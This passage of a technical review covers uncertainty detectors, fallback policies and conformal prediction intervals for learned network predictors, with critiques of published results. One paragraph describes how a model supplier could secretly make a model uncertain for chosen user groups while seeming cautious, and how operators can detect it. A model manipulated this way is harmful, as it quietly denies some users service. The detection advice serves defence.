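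The distance correction is the researchers' own addition. It leaves the uncertainty unchanged for inputs whose internal representation is within the distance from the training data that covers 99.5% of validation cases. Beyond that distance it adds uncertainty, and at twice the distance the addition is 46% of the maximum possible. The corrected network was the most consistent, though not always the best. An operator who had tested only with three unknown classes might have picked the energy-based classifier, which nearly failed with eight.

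The ordinary networks were also overconfident about known traffic. As Talpini and colleagues discarded more of the low-confidence predictions, the accuracy of the Bayesian networks and the random forest kept rising. The ordinary networks' accuracy rose at first and then fell, because some of their most confident answers were wrong.

Detecting applications that are missing from the training data is easier than detecting unreliable delay predictions, because an application is either in the data or not. Delay errors vary in size, and a predictor may still be accurate on an unfamiliar input.

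### Can others reproduce the detectors?

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce two published run-time detectors of unreliable classifier predictions, SelfChecker and DeepInfer, and adapted a third tool, Prophecy. SelfChecker raises an alarm when most of a network's inner layers indicate a different class from the final output. DeepInfer derives conditions on the inputs from the network's weights and counts how many of them a new input violates. Prophecy extracts rules from the activity of individual neurons.

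A replication study reproduced DeepInfer's published results on two of four datasets. It closely reproduced SelfChecker's results on the one image classifier supplied with that tool, where SelfChecker flagged 64% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones. Neither tool ran on the other's type of data until the researchers changed the code. The two original papers defined "positive" differently, so their scores were not comparable.

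The study's comparison of the three tools, which put DeepInfer first on average, looks unreliable too. One classifier of bank customers got 202 of 1,058 test cases wrong, but the number of wrong answers is given as 648 in the DeepInfer results and 538 in the SelfChecker results. For all 30 classifiers, the number of correct verdicts attributed to DeepInfer equals the number of cases the classifier got right, so the scores seem to measure the classifiers' accuracy and not DeepInfer's.

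None of the data came from communication networks. Still, an operator should repeat the test on its own model before relying on a detector's published score, starting by counting how many of the model's predictions were wrong.

### How many predictions to keep

A lower uncertainty threshold avoids more errors but also discards more good predictions. In the invented example below, a delay predictor makes 1,000 predictions, and 100 of them exceed the error limit. The program ranks them by uncertainty and sends the most uncertain ones to the fallback. The last two columns give the total penalty, which is 1 for each use of the fallback plus either 5 or 20 for each wrong prediction that the system acts on. For now, the example assumes that the fallback is always right.

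| Predictions kept | Wrong ones among them | Error rate | Good predictions discarded | Cost if an error costs 5 | Cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 900 | 45 | 5% | 45 | 325 | 1,000 |
| 800 | 24 | 3% | 124 | 320 | 680 |
| 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 309 | 445 | 580 |
| 400 | 4 | 1% | 504 | 620 | 680 |

Discarding the first 100 predictions removes 55 errors. Reducing the number of predictions kept from 600 to 400 removes only five more errors and uses the fallback 200 more times. If an error is 5 times as bad as using the fallback once, the operator should keep about 800 predictions, and if it is 20 times as bad, about 600.

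The general rule goes back to Chow in 1957, and Rabanser describes it in a thesis on models that can decline to answer. The system should use the fallback when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from falling back. If an error is 20 times as bad as falling back, the system should fall back when the chance of an error is above 5%. The rule needs trustworthy probabilities, whereas the table needs only a ranking and test cases with known outcomes.

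With a perfect signal, the system would discard exactly the 100 wrong predictions. Rabanser attributes the gap between real and perfect signals to five sources: noise in the data, limits of the model, errors in the ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. If delays vary at random by more than the error limit, no signal can identify in advance which predictions will miss it.

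The table also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If a link failure makes half of all inputs unfamiliar, a threshold that normally rejects 20% of predictions may reject 60%. The operator should estimate the fallback's workload separately for failures and overloads.

### Is the fallback itself safe?

Suppose the fallback in the example also misses the error limit in 25% of the cases it receives. Sending it 400 cases and keeping the other 600 predictions avoids 91 of the predictor's errors, but the fallback makes 100, so the system does worse than with no check. Because the fallback receives the hardest cases, the operator needs to measure its error on those rather than on typical cases.

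Common fallbacks for a delay predictor have different weaknesses:

- A queueing formula answers at once. However, it did worst on the burstiest traffic in the RouteNet-Fermi tests, and unusual bursts are a likely reason for an alarm.
- A packet-level simulator copes with bursts but is too slow for urgent decisions.
- A worst-case bound from network calculus errs on the safe side, so the routing program rejects many good configurations.
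- Keeping the current routing is sensible when the doubtful prediction concerns an optional change. It does not help when a link failure has broken the current routes.

A cautious fallback can also use more computing resources. In the cluster experiment, Gohil and colleagues included a more conservative scaling rule, which had the fewest violations of any method but used up to three times as much processor time.

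In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) searched for conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several established algorithms. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, the learned congestion controller Sage achieved 94% less throughput than the widely used algorithm BBR. Across Sage, Pensieve and a load balancer called Park, performance in the worst cases was 43–64% below what was achievable. Different established algorithms did best in different conditions, so always falling back to the same one will sometimes be a poor choice.

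ReGuard compares the controller's decisions with those of the algorithm that did best in the same conditions, and derives simple rules for recognising risky states. When a rule matches, ReGuard moves the controller's decision a limited amount towards the better algorithm's, rather than handing over control completely. Otherwise it leaves the decision unchanged. One round of this process closed 79–85% of the worst gaps without harming normal performance, and the protected controllers also did better in difficult conditions found by other search tools.

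The rules may catch failures that an uncertainty signal misses, since a controller can be confident and wrong. But they come only from failures that the search found in the controller's training environment. If that environment is a simulator, the rules could miss failures that occur only on real equipment.

The model's supplier can also misuse a fallback. Rabanser shows that a supplier could deliberately make a model uncertain about chosen groups of users while keeping its overall accuracy high. Those users would always get the fallback, and the system would appear merely cautious. Operators can look for this by comparing the model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy in each group, because predictions made artificially uncertain are much more accurate than their confidence implies.

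### Many devices switching at once

A link failure or traffic surge affects many devices at once, so their alarms are likely to coincide. The experiments above do not test this, because the video study emulated a player and a server, and the cluster study had one central scheduler.

The fallback can run out of capacity. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 configurations an hour and normally sends 2% of them to a simulator that takes ten minutes each. Four processors can handle the resulting 200 minutes of computing per hour. If a failure makes all 1,000 predictions uncertain, those processors need almost 42 hours to simulate all the configurations. Similarly, if the fallback sends flagged storage requests to two drives, flagging every request could double the load on drives that are already busy.

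Another risk is that many devices fall back at the same time and overload part of the network. Suppose 40 routers each send 0.3 Gb/s, split equally between two 10 Gb/s links, so each link has a load of 60%. A router that falls back sends all its traffic over the shorter path. If one router switches, the load on that link rises to 61.5%, which is harmless. If all 40 switch, it rises to 120%, and packets are lost. A test that switches one router at a time would miss this problem.

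Falling back can also cause oscillation. The fallback changes the traffic, the inputs may then resemble the training data again, and the routers return to the model and trigger the next alarm. Engineers usually prevent this with separate thresholds for leaving the model and returning to it. For example, a router might leave when the model's uncertainty exceeds 5 ms and return only after the uncertainty has stayed below 3 ms for ten minutes. Random waiting times keep the routers from all returning at once.

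Waiting times are less useful when routers stop using the model, because each router keeps acting on suspect predictions while it waits. Choosing a fallback that the network can handle when every device uses it is safer. A testbed can confirm this by triggering all the alarms at once under heavy load and with a failed link.

Gohil and colleagues suggest retraining when most predictions in some period are uncertain. An operator could similarly look at how many devices raise alarms, treating an alarm on one router as a possible fault in its measurements and alarms on all routers as a change in the network.

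## Experiments with prediction intervals on optical and radio links

Engineers had to tune the thresholds for the detectors in the previous section, but on an optical path the receiver determines the threshold. It can decode a signal only if the optical signal-to-noise ratio (OSNR), measured in decibels (dB), is above a known minimum, so an operator can compare a prediction interval for the OSNR directly with that minimum.

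### Safety margins on optical paths

The minimum OSNR depends on the modulation format, which determines how many bits each symbol carries. *Conformal Risk Control for QoT-Aware Lightpath Feasibility Under Technology-Driven Domain Shift* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 dB for 8-QAM (three bits), 17 dB for 16-QAM (four bits) and 21 dB for 32-QAM (five bits). Suppose a path's true OSNR is 17.5 dB and the model predicts 16.5 dB. The operator then chooses 8-QAM and loses a quarter of the capacity that 16-QAM would have given. If the true OSNR is 16.5 dB and the model predicts 17.5 dB, the operator chooses 16-QAM and the connection fails.

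Operators therefore keep a safety margin, using a format only if the predicted quality is well above the minimum. The margin also allows for ageing equipment. *A Probabilistic Optical-Layer Surrogate for Risk-Aware Control-Plane Decision Making* (Karanam, 2026) reports an average margin of 7.3 dB across 11,209 snapshots from Alibaba's production optical network. This is more than the gap between the minimums given above for 8-QAM and 32-QAM. More reliable predictions would let operators use some of the capacity that the margin leaves unused.

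### From yes-or-no answers to intervals

The earliest learned models of transmission quality were classifiers that predicted whether a path would work. Their output applies to one modulation format and doesn't show how close the path is to failing. Later models predicted the optical signal-to-noise ratio (OSNR), and in 2019 Tanimura and colleagues used dropout in a neural network to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. Other studies then used Bayesian networks, quantile regression and recalibrated intervals.

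*Policy-driven Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy QoT Estimation* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and argues that all of these methods depend too much on their training data. New fibre or amplifiers change the relation between a path's features and its OSNR, so an interval learned on the old equipment may no longer contain the true value. The paper's alternative, Conformal QoT, sets the interval's width from errors measured on the new equipment.

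### Conformal QoT and its decision rules

Conformal QoT adds two layers to an existing predictor. The first uses split conformal prediction to put a 90% interval of the same width around every predicted OSNR. The second decides whether to accept a path. Its cautious rule accepts a path only if the whole interval is above the minimum OSNR, while its permissive rule accepts it if the top of the interval is above the minimum plus an allowance of up to 0.1 dB.

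The researchers trained a model on single-core fibre and applied it to multi-core fibre, using public datasets for one US network layout. The model was a set of boosted decision trees, but the conformal layer uses only the model's outputs, so it would work the same way on a neural network. They compared the conformal interval with the spread of predictions from several training runs.

| Training data | Average error | Spread between runs: width, coverage | Conformal interval: width, coverage |
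|---|---|---|---|
| Old fibre only | 1.97 dB | 0.04 dB, 0% | 4.17 dB, 90% |
| Old fibre, then 20% of the new data | 0.03 dB | 0.01 dB, 18% | 0.11 dB, 90% |
| New fibre only | 0.02 dB | 0.02 dB, 32% | 0.10 dB, 91% |

In the first row, the ensemble members differed by only a few hundredths of a decibel, but all of them were off by about 2 dB.

The next table gives the decisions for the model trained only on the old fibre, as shares of all test paths. The baseline compares the predicted OSNR with the minimum and uses no interval.

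| Rule | Rightly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29.4% | 22.3% | 48.3% | 0.0% |
| Permissive | 62.2% | 0.3% | 37.2% | 0.3% |
| Cautious | 32.9% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 29.7% |

The paper reports this as a rise in accuracy from 77.7% to 99.4%, but the size of the improvement is doubtful because the baseline row is inconsistent with the other two. Every row should describe the same paths, so the share of paths that really work (those rightly accepted plus those wrongly rejected) should be the same in each. It is 29.4% in the baseline row and about 62.5% in the others.

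The permissive rule's high accuracy may come from correcting a nearly constant error. The average error was 1.97 dB and the root mean square error 1.98 dB, so the size of the errors had a standard deviation of only √(1.98² − 1.97²) ≈ 0.2 dB. The permissive rule adds half the interval's width (2.09 dB) to each prediction and subtracts the 0.1 dB allowance, which raises the prediction by 1.99 dB. If the model always predicted too low, this almost exactly cancels its error. In that case, an operator could instead add 1.97 dB to every prediction and calibrate on the remaining errors with separate data, which would probably shrink the interval from over 4 dB to less than 1 dB.

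### Seventeen technology changes

The same group's longer follow-up study, which supplied the minimums above, supports this explanation. Rezaei and colleagues tested 17 changes of fibre, amplifier or switching equipment, with ten random data splits for each. They also used quantile regression to train an ordinary 90% interval on the old equipment and left it uncalibrated.

| What changed | Uncalibrated coverage | Conformal coverage | Conformal width | Accuracy, cautious rule | Accuracy, permissive rule |
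|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre, amplifier and switching | 0% | 91.7% | 4.20 dB | 70.7% | 99.4% |
| Fibre and amplifier | 0% | 91.5% | 4.16 dB | 71.0% | 99.4% |
| Amplifier | 0% | 94.4% | 4.66 dB | 67.5% | 99.5% |
| Fibre | 3.3% | 91.1% | 0.70 dB | 99.2% | 96.1% |
| Switching, multi-core fibre | 82.7% | 91.0% | 0.18 dB | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Switching, single-mode fibre | 82.2% | 91.1% | 0.24 dB | 99.2% | 99.6% |

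The permissive rule corrected the model's low predictions with new amplifiers, but with new fibre, where the model predicted too high, the rule did worse than the predictions alone. The direction of the error can be read from the calibration data, but not before some paths on the new equipment have been measured. The researchers suggest intervals with different widths above and below the prediction, but have not yet tested them.

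Conformal coverage reached 90% in all 170 trials, which consisted of ten splits for each of 17 changes. The ten splits for each change reuse the same pool of paths, so the results are strong evidence about 17 cases rather than 170 independent ones.

The guarantee applies to the interval, not to the decision to accept a path. The cautious rule accepts a bad path only if the true OSNR is below the interval, so at most 10% of all paths can be wrongly accepted. In the Conformal QoT test, the rule accepted only 33% of paths, so the guarantee alone would allow 30% of the accepted paths to fail, although none did.

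### How many measured paths

Conformal QoT needed 20% of the data from the new fibre. In the follow-up, 20% of the same dataset is about 176,000 paths, far more than any operator could measure on newly installed fibre.

The follow-up found that 1,000 paths were enough and 500 were not. It uses a stricter procedure, which should give at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence for the particular calibration set the operator has. The program tries 60 widths and accepts a width only if an upper confidence limit on its miss rate is at most 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, with the 5% risk divided equally among the 60 widths, would put this limit above the observed miss rate by

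√(ln(60/0.05) / (2n))

where n is the number of calibration paths. This is 8.4 percentage points for 500 paths, so a width passes only if it misses at most 1.6% of them. For 1,000 paths it can miss 4.0%, and for 176,000 it can miss 9.6%. The reported coverage fits these figures well. With 500 paths, the program found an acceptable width in only 107 of the 170 trials.

Most of this demand comes from the method. An engineer can choose a higher rank among the sorted errors, as the section on conformal prediction explained. With 99 independent paths, using the 95th smallest error gives at least 90% coverage with 97% confidence. A carrier that has just installed new amplifiers could plausibly measure 99 paths.

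### Accept, reject or ask an engineer

The two rules accept or reject every path. An operator can instead have the program accept a path if the whole interval is above the minimum, reject it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise send it to an engineer. The invented paths below request 16-QAM, which needs 17 dB. The two interval half-widths are roughly those in the follow-up after a change of fibre and after a change of amplifier.

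| Predicted OSNR | Interval with ±0.35 dB | Decision | Interval with ±2.1 dB | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 dB | 19.15–19.85 | Accept | 17.4–21.6 | Accept |
| 18.0 dB | 17.65–18.35 | Accept | 15.9–20.1 | Engineer |
| 17.2 dB | 16.85–17.55 | Engineer | 15.1–19.3 | Engineer |
| 14.5 dB | 14.15–14.85 | Reject | 12.4–16.6 | Reject |

If predictions are spread evenly between 12 and 22 dB, the engineer has to handle 7% of paths with the narrow interval and 42% with the wide one. Correcting the model's constant error first would therefore save the engineer a lot of work.

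The engineer could run the physical simulator GNPy with fresh measurements of each fibre span. Karanam timed GNPy at 2.6 seconds per path, which is fast enough for a few doubtful paths but not for thousands of candidates. The program could also automatically offer a slower format, such as 8-QAM. For the path at 17.2 dB, the bottom of the narrow interval is far above the 14 dB that 8-QAM needs.

A wrong automatic decision requires the true OSNR to be outside the interval, so a 90% interval limits wrong decisions to 10% of all paths. With the wide interval, the program decides only 58% of paths itself, and up to 17% of those decisions could be wrong, which few operators would accept. An operator who wants at most one wrong decision per 1,000 paths needs at least 999 calibration paths and a wider interval.

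### A full distribution for the controller

Karanam trained a mixture density network on 10,000 simulated paths to predict the whole distribution of a path's margin. For each candidate path, the controller calculates the violation probability, which is the probability that the signal quality Q is below the minimum for the chosen format:

ρ = Pr(Q < Q_min)

The controller rejects paths whose violation probability ρ exceeds a set limit and picks the remaining path with the lowest ρ. For example, one path might have an expected margin of 1 dB with a standard deviation of 1 dB, and another 1.5 dB with a standard deviation of 2 dB. If both margins are normally distributed, the violation probabilities are 16% and 23%, so the controller picks the first path even though its expected margin is smaller.

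In a simulated network, this made little difference:

| Rule for choosing a path | Requests blocked | Violations | Spectrum in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path that the simulator approves | 40.5% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Highest predicted margin | 39.7% | 5.4% | 64.6% |
| Predicted margin above a fixed reserve | 45.4% | 2.1% | 57.0% |
| Lowest violation probability | 39.5% | 5.4% | 65.2% |

The distribution gave the same violation rate as a plain prediction, and Karanam notes that the gains in blocking and spectrum use are small and come from a single run.

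The distribution looked more useful for ageing equipment. In a simulation, the amplifiers on 200 paths became steadily noisier. A controller that rerouted a path once its predicted margin fell below zero acted too late on 39.5% of the paths. Rerouting when the violation probability exceeded 30% cut this to 1.5%, but 47% of the paths moved while they still had more than 1 dB of margin. With a limit of 20%, no path failed, but 71% moved with more than 1 dB left. The experiment didn't test a plain prediction with a fixed reserve of, say, 1 dB, which might have done as well.

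The intervals did not transfer to another emulator. A version of the model reduced to three inputs had 84% coverage on traces from GNPy but 25% on traces from Mininet-Optical, against a target of 80%. Its ranking of paths was partly preserved, so Karanam suggests that a controller could still use it for ranking but should not rely on the probabilities.

The average error was 3.44 dB on the Alibaba snapshots, compared with 0.43 dB on simulated paths in the same conditions. A mismatch between simulator and network is the more natural explanation for this gap. Karanam instead attributes it to the narrow range of the Alibaba data, which seems unlikely because the simulated paths covered the same regime. The real margins had a standard deviation of only 0.45 dB, so a model that always predicted their average would have been about eight times as accurate. Karanam also did not check whether paths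 with a predicted violation probability of 10% fail 10% of the time.

### Radio tasks with a fixed budget

Su and colleagues tested their method, which fixes the size of the prediction set first and then estimates the miss probability, on three simulated radio tasks:

- **Interference.** A Wi-Fi receiver has to find which of four subcarriers (narrow frequency channels) contains interference, and can protect only a limited number.
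- **Location.** A base station focuses its beam at a user's estimated distance. The set contains the distances at which the beam keeps at least 70%, 80% or 90% of its best gain.
- **Beam choice.** A base station can try one, two or three of its eight beams to find the strongest.

The baseline adds up the model's own probabilities for the options outside the set. The conformal estimate uses scores instead. Each option's score is, for example, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it, so unlikely options have high scores. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the true answers in the calibration data and q is the lowest score left out of the set, the estimated miss probability is

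α̂ = (s₁ + … + sₙ + q) / ((n + 1) q)

Suppose 99 calibration scores average 0.2. If the most probable excluded beam has a probability of 1%, q is 4.6 and the estimate is 5.3%. If its probability is 20%, q is 1.6 and the estimate rises to 13%.

The guarantee concerns a quantity that equals 1/α̂ for a miss and 0 otherwise, and its expected value is at most 1. The proof uses the ratio of the new case's true score to the average of all n + 1 scores, which has an expected value of 1 by exchangeability. A miss means that the true score is at least q, which makes the ratio at least 1/α̂. The quantity therefore never exceeds the ratio, so its expected value is at most 1.

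Over 500 random splits per setting, the conformal estimates kept this average at or below 1 for every budget and signal level. The baseline's average often exceeded 1, most severely in the location task, where it gave near-zero miss probabilities to many cases that were misses. The conformal estimates were much more accurate than the baseline in the location task and about as accurate for interference. For beam choice, the basic conformal estimate was too pessimistic and less accurate than the baseline, but a variant that sets the scores of covered answers to zero fixed most of this. The guarantee holds only on average, so the estimate for one user can still be too low.

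### Changing radio channels

In those tests, the calibration data and the test data came from the same conditions. *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the conditions differ and the controller has no data from the new conditions. It uses weighted conformal prediction, with weights that a neural network estimates from a description of the conditions, such as "residential, stationary".

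One test used recorded 5G traffic and a classifier that assigns each user's traffic to one of four types. The researchers calibrated on users driving in mixed areas and tested on stationary residential users. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target, but the weighted version met it. With a 10% allowed miss rate, the weighted sets contained 1.26 traffic types on average, compared with 1.54 for a simpler method that requires higher coverage everywhere. In a simulated scheduling task, ordinary conformal prediction always underestimated the average delay. Weighted conformal methods assume that only the mix of inputs changes between calibration and testing.

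A base station serving fast-moving users may need several predictions in a row to be right. In *TRACE-CRC*, Rezaei, Sattari and colleagues (2026) predicted the next 20 states of a simulated radio channel, over about 0.7 milliseconds, for users moving at 30–120 km/h. Separate conformal intervals for each step covered at least 85.5% of cases at every step, but they covered all 20 steps in only 71% of sequences. *TRACE-CRC* calibrates on whole sequences, scales the interval at each step to its typical error, and uses wider intervals for sequences that look hard to predict. It covered 93.3% of sequences, with error limits 27% larger on average than those of the separate intervals. A standard correction for multiple steps covered 96.8% but needed limits 86% larger. The researchers warn that the coverage guarantee may fail if speeds, signal strength or obstructions change after calibration.

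### Calibrating on a carrier's own network

None of these studies used intervals to control a carrier's equipment. The Alibaba snapshots and the 5G traffic are recordings, and the other radio data are simulated. The optical datasets contain hundreds of thousands of paths for each technology, so they almost certainly come from a physical model too. *Uncertainty Estimation for Path Loss and Radio Metric Models* (2025) describes conformal prediction as not yet widely considered for radio planning.

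A carrier also can't calibrate on a random sample of candidate paths, because it can measure the OSNR only on paths it has lit, and it lights only those it expects to work. Conformal QoT drew its calibration paths at random from all candidates, including the 37.5% that don't work. All the paths in the Alibaba data worked, with several decibels to spare. Errors on such paths may be a poor guide to errors on long or heavily loaded routes near the minimum OSNR, where it is hard to decide whether a path will work. Weighting cannot correct this, because the calibration data contain no paths of that kind.

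The carrier could fill the gap by using spare spectrum to send test signals over a random sample of the paths its current rule rejects. About 100 such measurements would support a separate 90% interval for borderline paths. Until it has them, it should send those paths to the simulator or an engineer.

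## What learned predictors did on live networks

The Puffer trial at Stanford University used a learned predictor to control live traffic, which none of the prediction intervals in the previous section did. It is the most complete public evidence of how such a predictor performs for real users. Puffer is a free website that streams live television. The trial randomly assigned each session to one of five methods for choosing the resolution of the next two-second video segment, and viewers did not know which method they had.

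### Five methods compared

*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) analysed 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing, from January to October 2019. An earlier draft (2019) covered only 458,801 streams because the trial was still running.

Their own method, Fugu, combines a neural predictor with a conventional planner. The predictor takes the sizes and transmission times of the last eight segments, the state of the connection, and the size of a proposed segment. It returns a probability for each of 21 ranges of transmission time. The planner looks five segments ahead and picks the sequence with the best expected score, which is picture quality minus penalties for stalls and changes in quality.

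| Method | Basis for its choice | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Neural predictor trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| Planner | Average of the last five throughput measurements | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| Cautious planner | The same average, used more conservatively | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Buffer-Based | Amount of video waiting in the player | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
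| Pensieve | Neural network that picks the resolution itself | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |

Fugu was the only method that consistently beat the simple Buffer-Based rule on both stalls and picture quality. Pensieve and the two planners had done better than Buffer-Based in their designers' tests, but on Puffer each had lower picture quality or more stalls.

### One value instead of a distribution

In August 2019, the researchers also ran a version of Fugu that used only the most likely transmission time. It spent about five times as much time stalled as the normal version, with no significant gain in picture quality. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only 39 days' worth of viewing, and the draft had put the increase at three to nine times.

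The distribution matters because even an unlikely slow download can cause a long stall. Suppose the player has 3 seconds of video in reserve, and a large segment has a 90% chance of arriving in 1 second and a 10% chance of taking 6. A planner that uses only the most likely time, 1 second, predicts no stall and sends the large segment. Fugu's planner uses both possible times and calculates an expected stall of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 seconds. It subtracts 100 dB of picture quality for each second of stalling, so the large segment's score drops by 30 dB, far more than any gain in quality could offset.

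This is good evidence that operators should use the predicted spread if they have one. Like the other learned spreads described earlier, however, it may not widen on an unfamiliar connection.

The neural network itself was also worth having. A linear model trained in the same way stalled 2.5 times as much as Fugu.

### Training in an emulator

Yan and colleagues trained another copy of Fugu in a network emulator that replayed recorded broadband speeds and added a fixed 40 ms delay. On the live site, this copy did far worse than the copy trained on Puffer's data, and worse than every other method in the trial. The recorded speeds were distributed markedly differently from those of Puffer's viewers. The emulator also left out effects such as changing delay and competing traffic.

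The emulator was also misleading as a test. In emulation, nearly every method offered a reasonable compromise between stalls and quality, and Pensieve stalled least. These results did not match how the methods compared on real connections.

Retraining Pensieve on network speeds recorded from Puffer sessions improved it, but it remained significantly worse than Buffer-Based and Fugu. A predictor can learn from records of past sessions because they include each segment's actual transmission time, which is the value it has to predict. Pensieve instead learns by making decisions, so it needs an environment that responds to them, and replaying recorded speeds only roughly approximates one.

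Puffer ran from one server in a university data centre and carried about 60 streams at a time. Yan and colleagues do not know whether the same trained predictor would work from another location.

### Why a year of data could not show a 20% difference

Yan and colleagues calculate that even a year of viewing per method would not be enough to detect a 20% reduction in stalling with 95% confidence. Only 24,328 of the 637,189 streams (4%) stalled, about 4,900 per method. If those stalls had been equally long, the margin of error on each method's stalling would have been about ±3%. The measured margins were ±13% to ±21%, the width expected from only about 90 to 230 equal stalls per method. They were this wide because viewing times and stalls vary so much that a few very bad streams dominate the total.

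Those margins come from about 2.5 years of viewing per method. Margins shrink roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so with one year they would be ±21% to ±33%, and a 20% difference could not be distinguished from noise. Halving the margins would take about ten years of viewing per method. But a company with 60 million simultaneous streams, roughly the number the researchers understand YouTube to have, collects as much viewing as the whole trial in seven seconds.

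The problem is harder for a network operator, because many of the failures that matter affect the whole network at once, so its millions of flows do not count as separate tests. If the network has 12 major link failures in a year and the predictor handles all of them correctly, the pass-count formula from the section on controlled tests shows only that the predictor fails in fewer than 22% of such events. These failures are too rare in live operation to certify the predictor, so the operator has to create them on a testbed.

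An operator who knows which conditions are bad can at least collect data there first. Connections slower than 6 Mb/s made up 14% of Puffer's viewing time but 83% of its stalls, which is about 30 times as much stalling per hour of viewing as on faster connections.

### A predictor that barely aged

Fugu's designers retrained its predictor every day on the previous two weeks of data. To check whether this helped, they ran versions last trained in February, March, April and May 2019 alongside the current one until January 2020. Over 490,596 streams, they found no benefit from daily retraining, even compared with a model 11 months old.

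The test divided 10.7 years of viewing among five versions, so by the same square-root rule the margins on stalling would be about ±14% to ±23%. The result rules out a collapse in performance, but the test could easily have missed a 10% increase in stalling from an old model.

*On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) compared the daily-retrained model with the February 2019 version over almost 900 days. Daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and cut stalling by about 4% on average, but the retrained model stalled half as much as the old one in some months and twice as much in others.

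The Memento paper attributes this to how the training examples were chosen. Puffer picked them at random, and most streaming sessions are alike, so each day's training set was full of near-duplicates and had few difficult cases. Memento measures how many similar examples surround each batch and tends to discard batches that have many. It retrains only when the stored examples cover noticeably more kinds of input than the last training set did.

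Memento ran on the live site for 292 days from October 2022 and retrained seven times, four of them in the first eight days. Video stalled 14% less with Memento than with the February 2019 model, but picture quality was about 0.1% lower. With 10.8 years of viewing per method, the margin of error on such a difference would be roughly 9% to 14%, so the gain is barely large enough to detect. The stronger evidence is that Memento's worst predictions improved consistently, both live and in three six-month replays of recorded data. The old model also aged slowly, since video using it still stalled only 0.24% of the time when the model was about four years old.

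Dietmüller and colleagues also tried choosing training examples on which an ensemble's predictions were most uncertain. This helped at first and then made the model worse. Some examples are uncertain because the communication network behaves randomly, so the training set slowly filled with noise. An operator who uses an uncertainty estimate to collect training data should therefore use only its epistemic part, if the estimate separates that from the aleatoric part.

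### Forecasts that aged on a cellular network

Predictions lost accuracy much faster on a large US mobile network. *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021) used daily measurements from up to 898 of the carrier's base stations, from January 2018 to March 2022, to forecast six quantities 180 days ahead, because the carrier needs about that long to plan and build extra capacity.

Forecasting traffic volume involves concept drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the quantity to be predicted. The error of a model trained in mid-2018 rose suddenly in April 2020, when the COVID-19 lockdown began, and fell again later that year. It then rose gradually from March 2021 to a peak in January 2022. Boosted trees, random forests, a nearest-neighbour method and a recurrent neural network all followed the same pattern. Training on a year of data instead of two weeks made little difference.

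Regular retraining reduced the average error for some quantities and increased it for others. The table gives the change compared with a model that is never retrained, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Retrained every | Number of retrainings | Traffic volume | Peak active users | Call drop rate | Gaps in voice calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 169 | −40% | −55% | +48% | 0% |
| 30 days | 39 | −31% | −44% | −1% | +3% |
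| 90 days | 13 | −17% | −16% | +8% | +42% |
| 180 days | 6 | −12% | 0% | −4% | +76% |
| 365 days | 3 | −2% | −5% | −6% | +6% |

Dropped calls and voice gaps are rare and come in bursts. Their standard deviations were 2.5 and 8.5 times their averages, compared with 0.8 times for traffic volume. Each retraining used only the latest 14 days, so a few bad days in that window could probably distort the model until the next retraining. LEAF's own method detects a change in the error, finds the inputs associated with it, and retrains on more examples from that region of the input data. Liu and colleagues report consistently lower errors than with periodic retraining, and up to 77% fewer retrainings.

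In their analysis of early 2022, errors were high at base stations whose traffic volume exceeded anything in the training data, which a simple input check would have caught. But errors were also more than ten times the training error at volumes between 0.6 and 1.3 million Mb, well inside the training range. Most of the largest errors came from suburban base stations, where people had changed their movements after the winter break. An input check would not have flagged these cases because the inputs looked ordinary.

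*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) reports that a mobile operator's model for predicting which customers will leave met its accuracy targets for up to about five months and then fell below them. The share of flagged customers who left dropped sharply, and the usual indicators of changed or missing inputs did not explain the drop. Fewer customers leaving overall would have the same effect, but input checks are not designed to detect that.

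### Why some predictors age and others do not

Recent studies find that predictors' accuracy changes differently over time, even on similar systems. *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN* (2026) trained a detector on one week of data from each of four mobile networks and left it unchanged. Judging by the paper's figures, the share of true cases detected fell by about one to four percentage points after a week on three of the networks. It fell more sharply on the fourth. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory load rather than network quantities. The error rose gradually for five of the eight processors, while others had isolated weeks of high error.

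The contrast between Fugu and the cellular forecasts suggests that it matters whether a predictor's inputs reflect changes in the network. Fugu predicts a few seconds ahead, and its inputs include the transmission times of the last eight segments. If a viewer's connection slows down, the inputs change at once, and the relation between recent and future transmission times probably stays much the same. The cellular model predicts half a year ahead, and measurements from autumn 2019 could not have shown that people would stay at home in April 2020.

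A delay predictor such as RouteNet should be closer to Fugu in this respect, because it computes delay from the current traffic and routing. It would lose accuracy when something outside its inputs changes, such as the router software or the burstiness of traffic. Traffic forecasting models would lose accuracy faster, so an operator who feeds a forecast into a delay predictor should expect to replace the forecasting model more often than the delay predictor.

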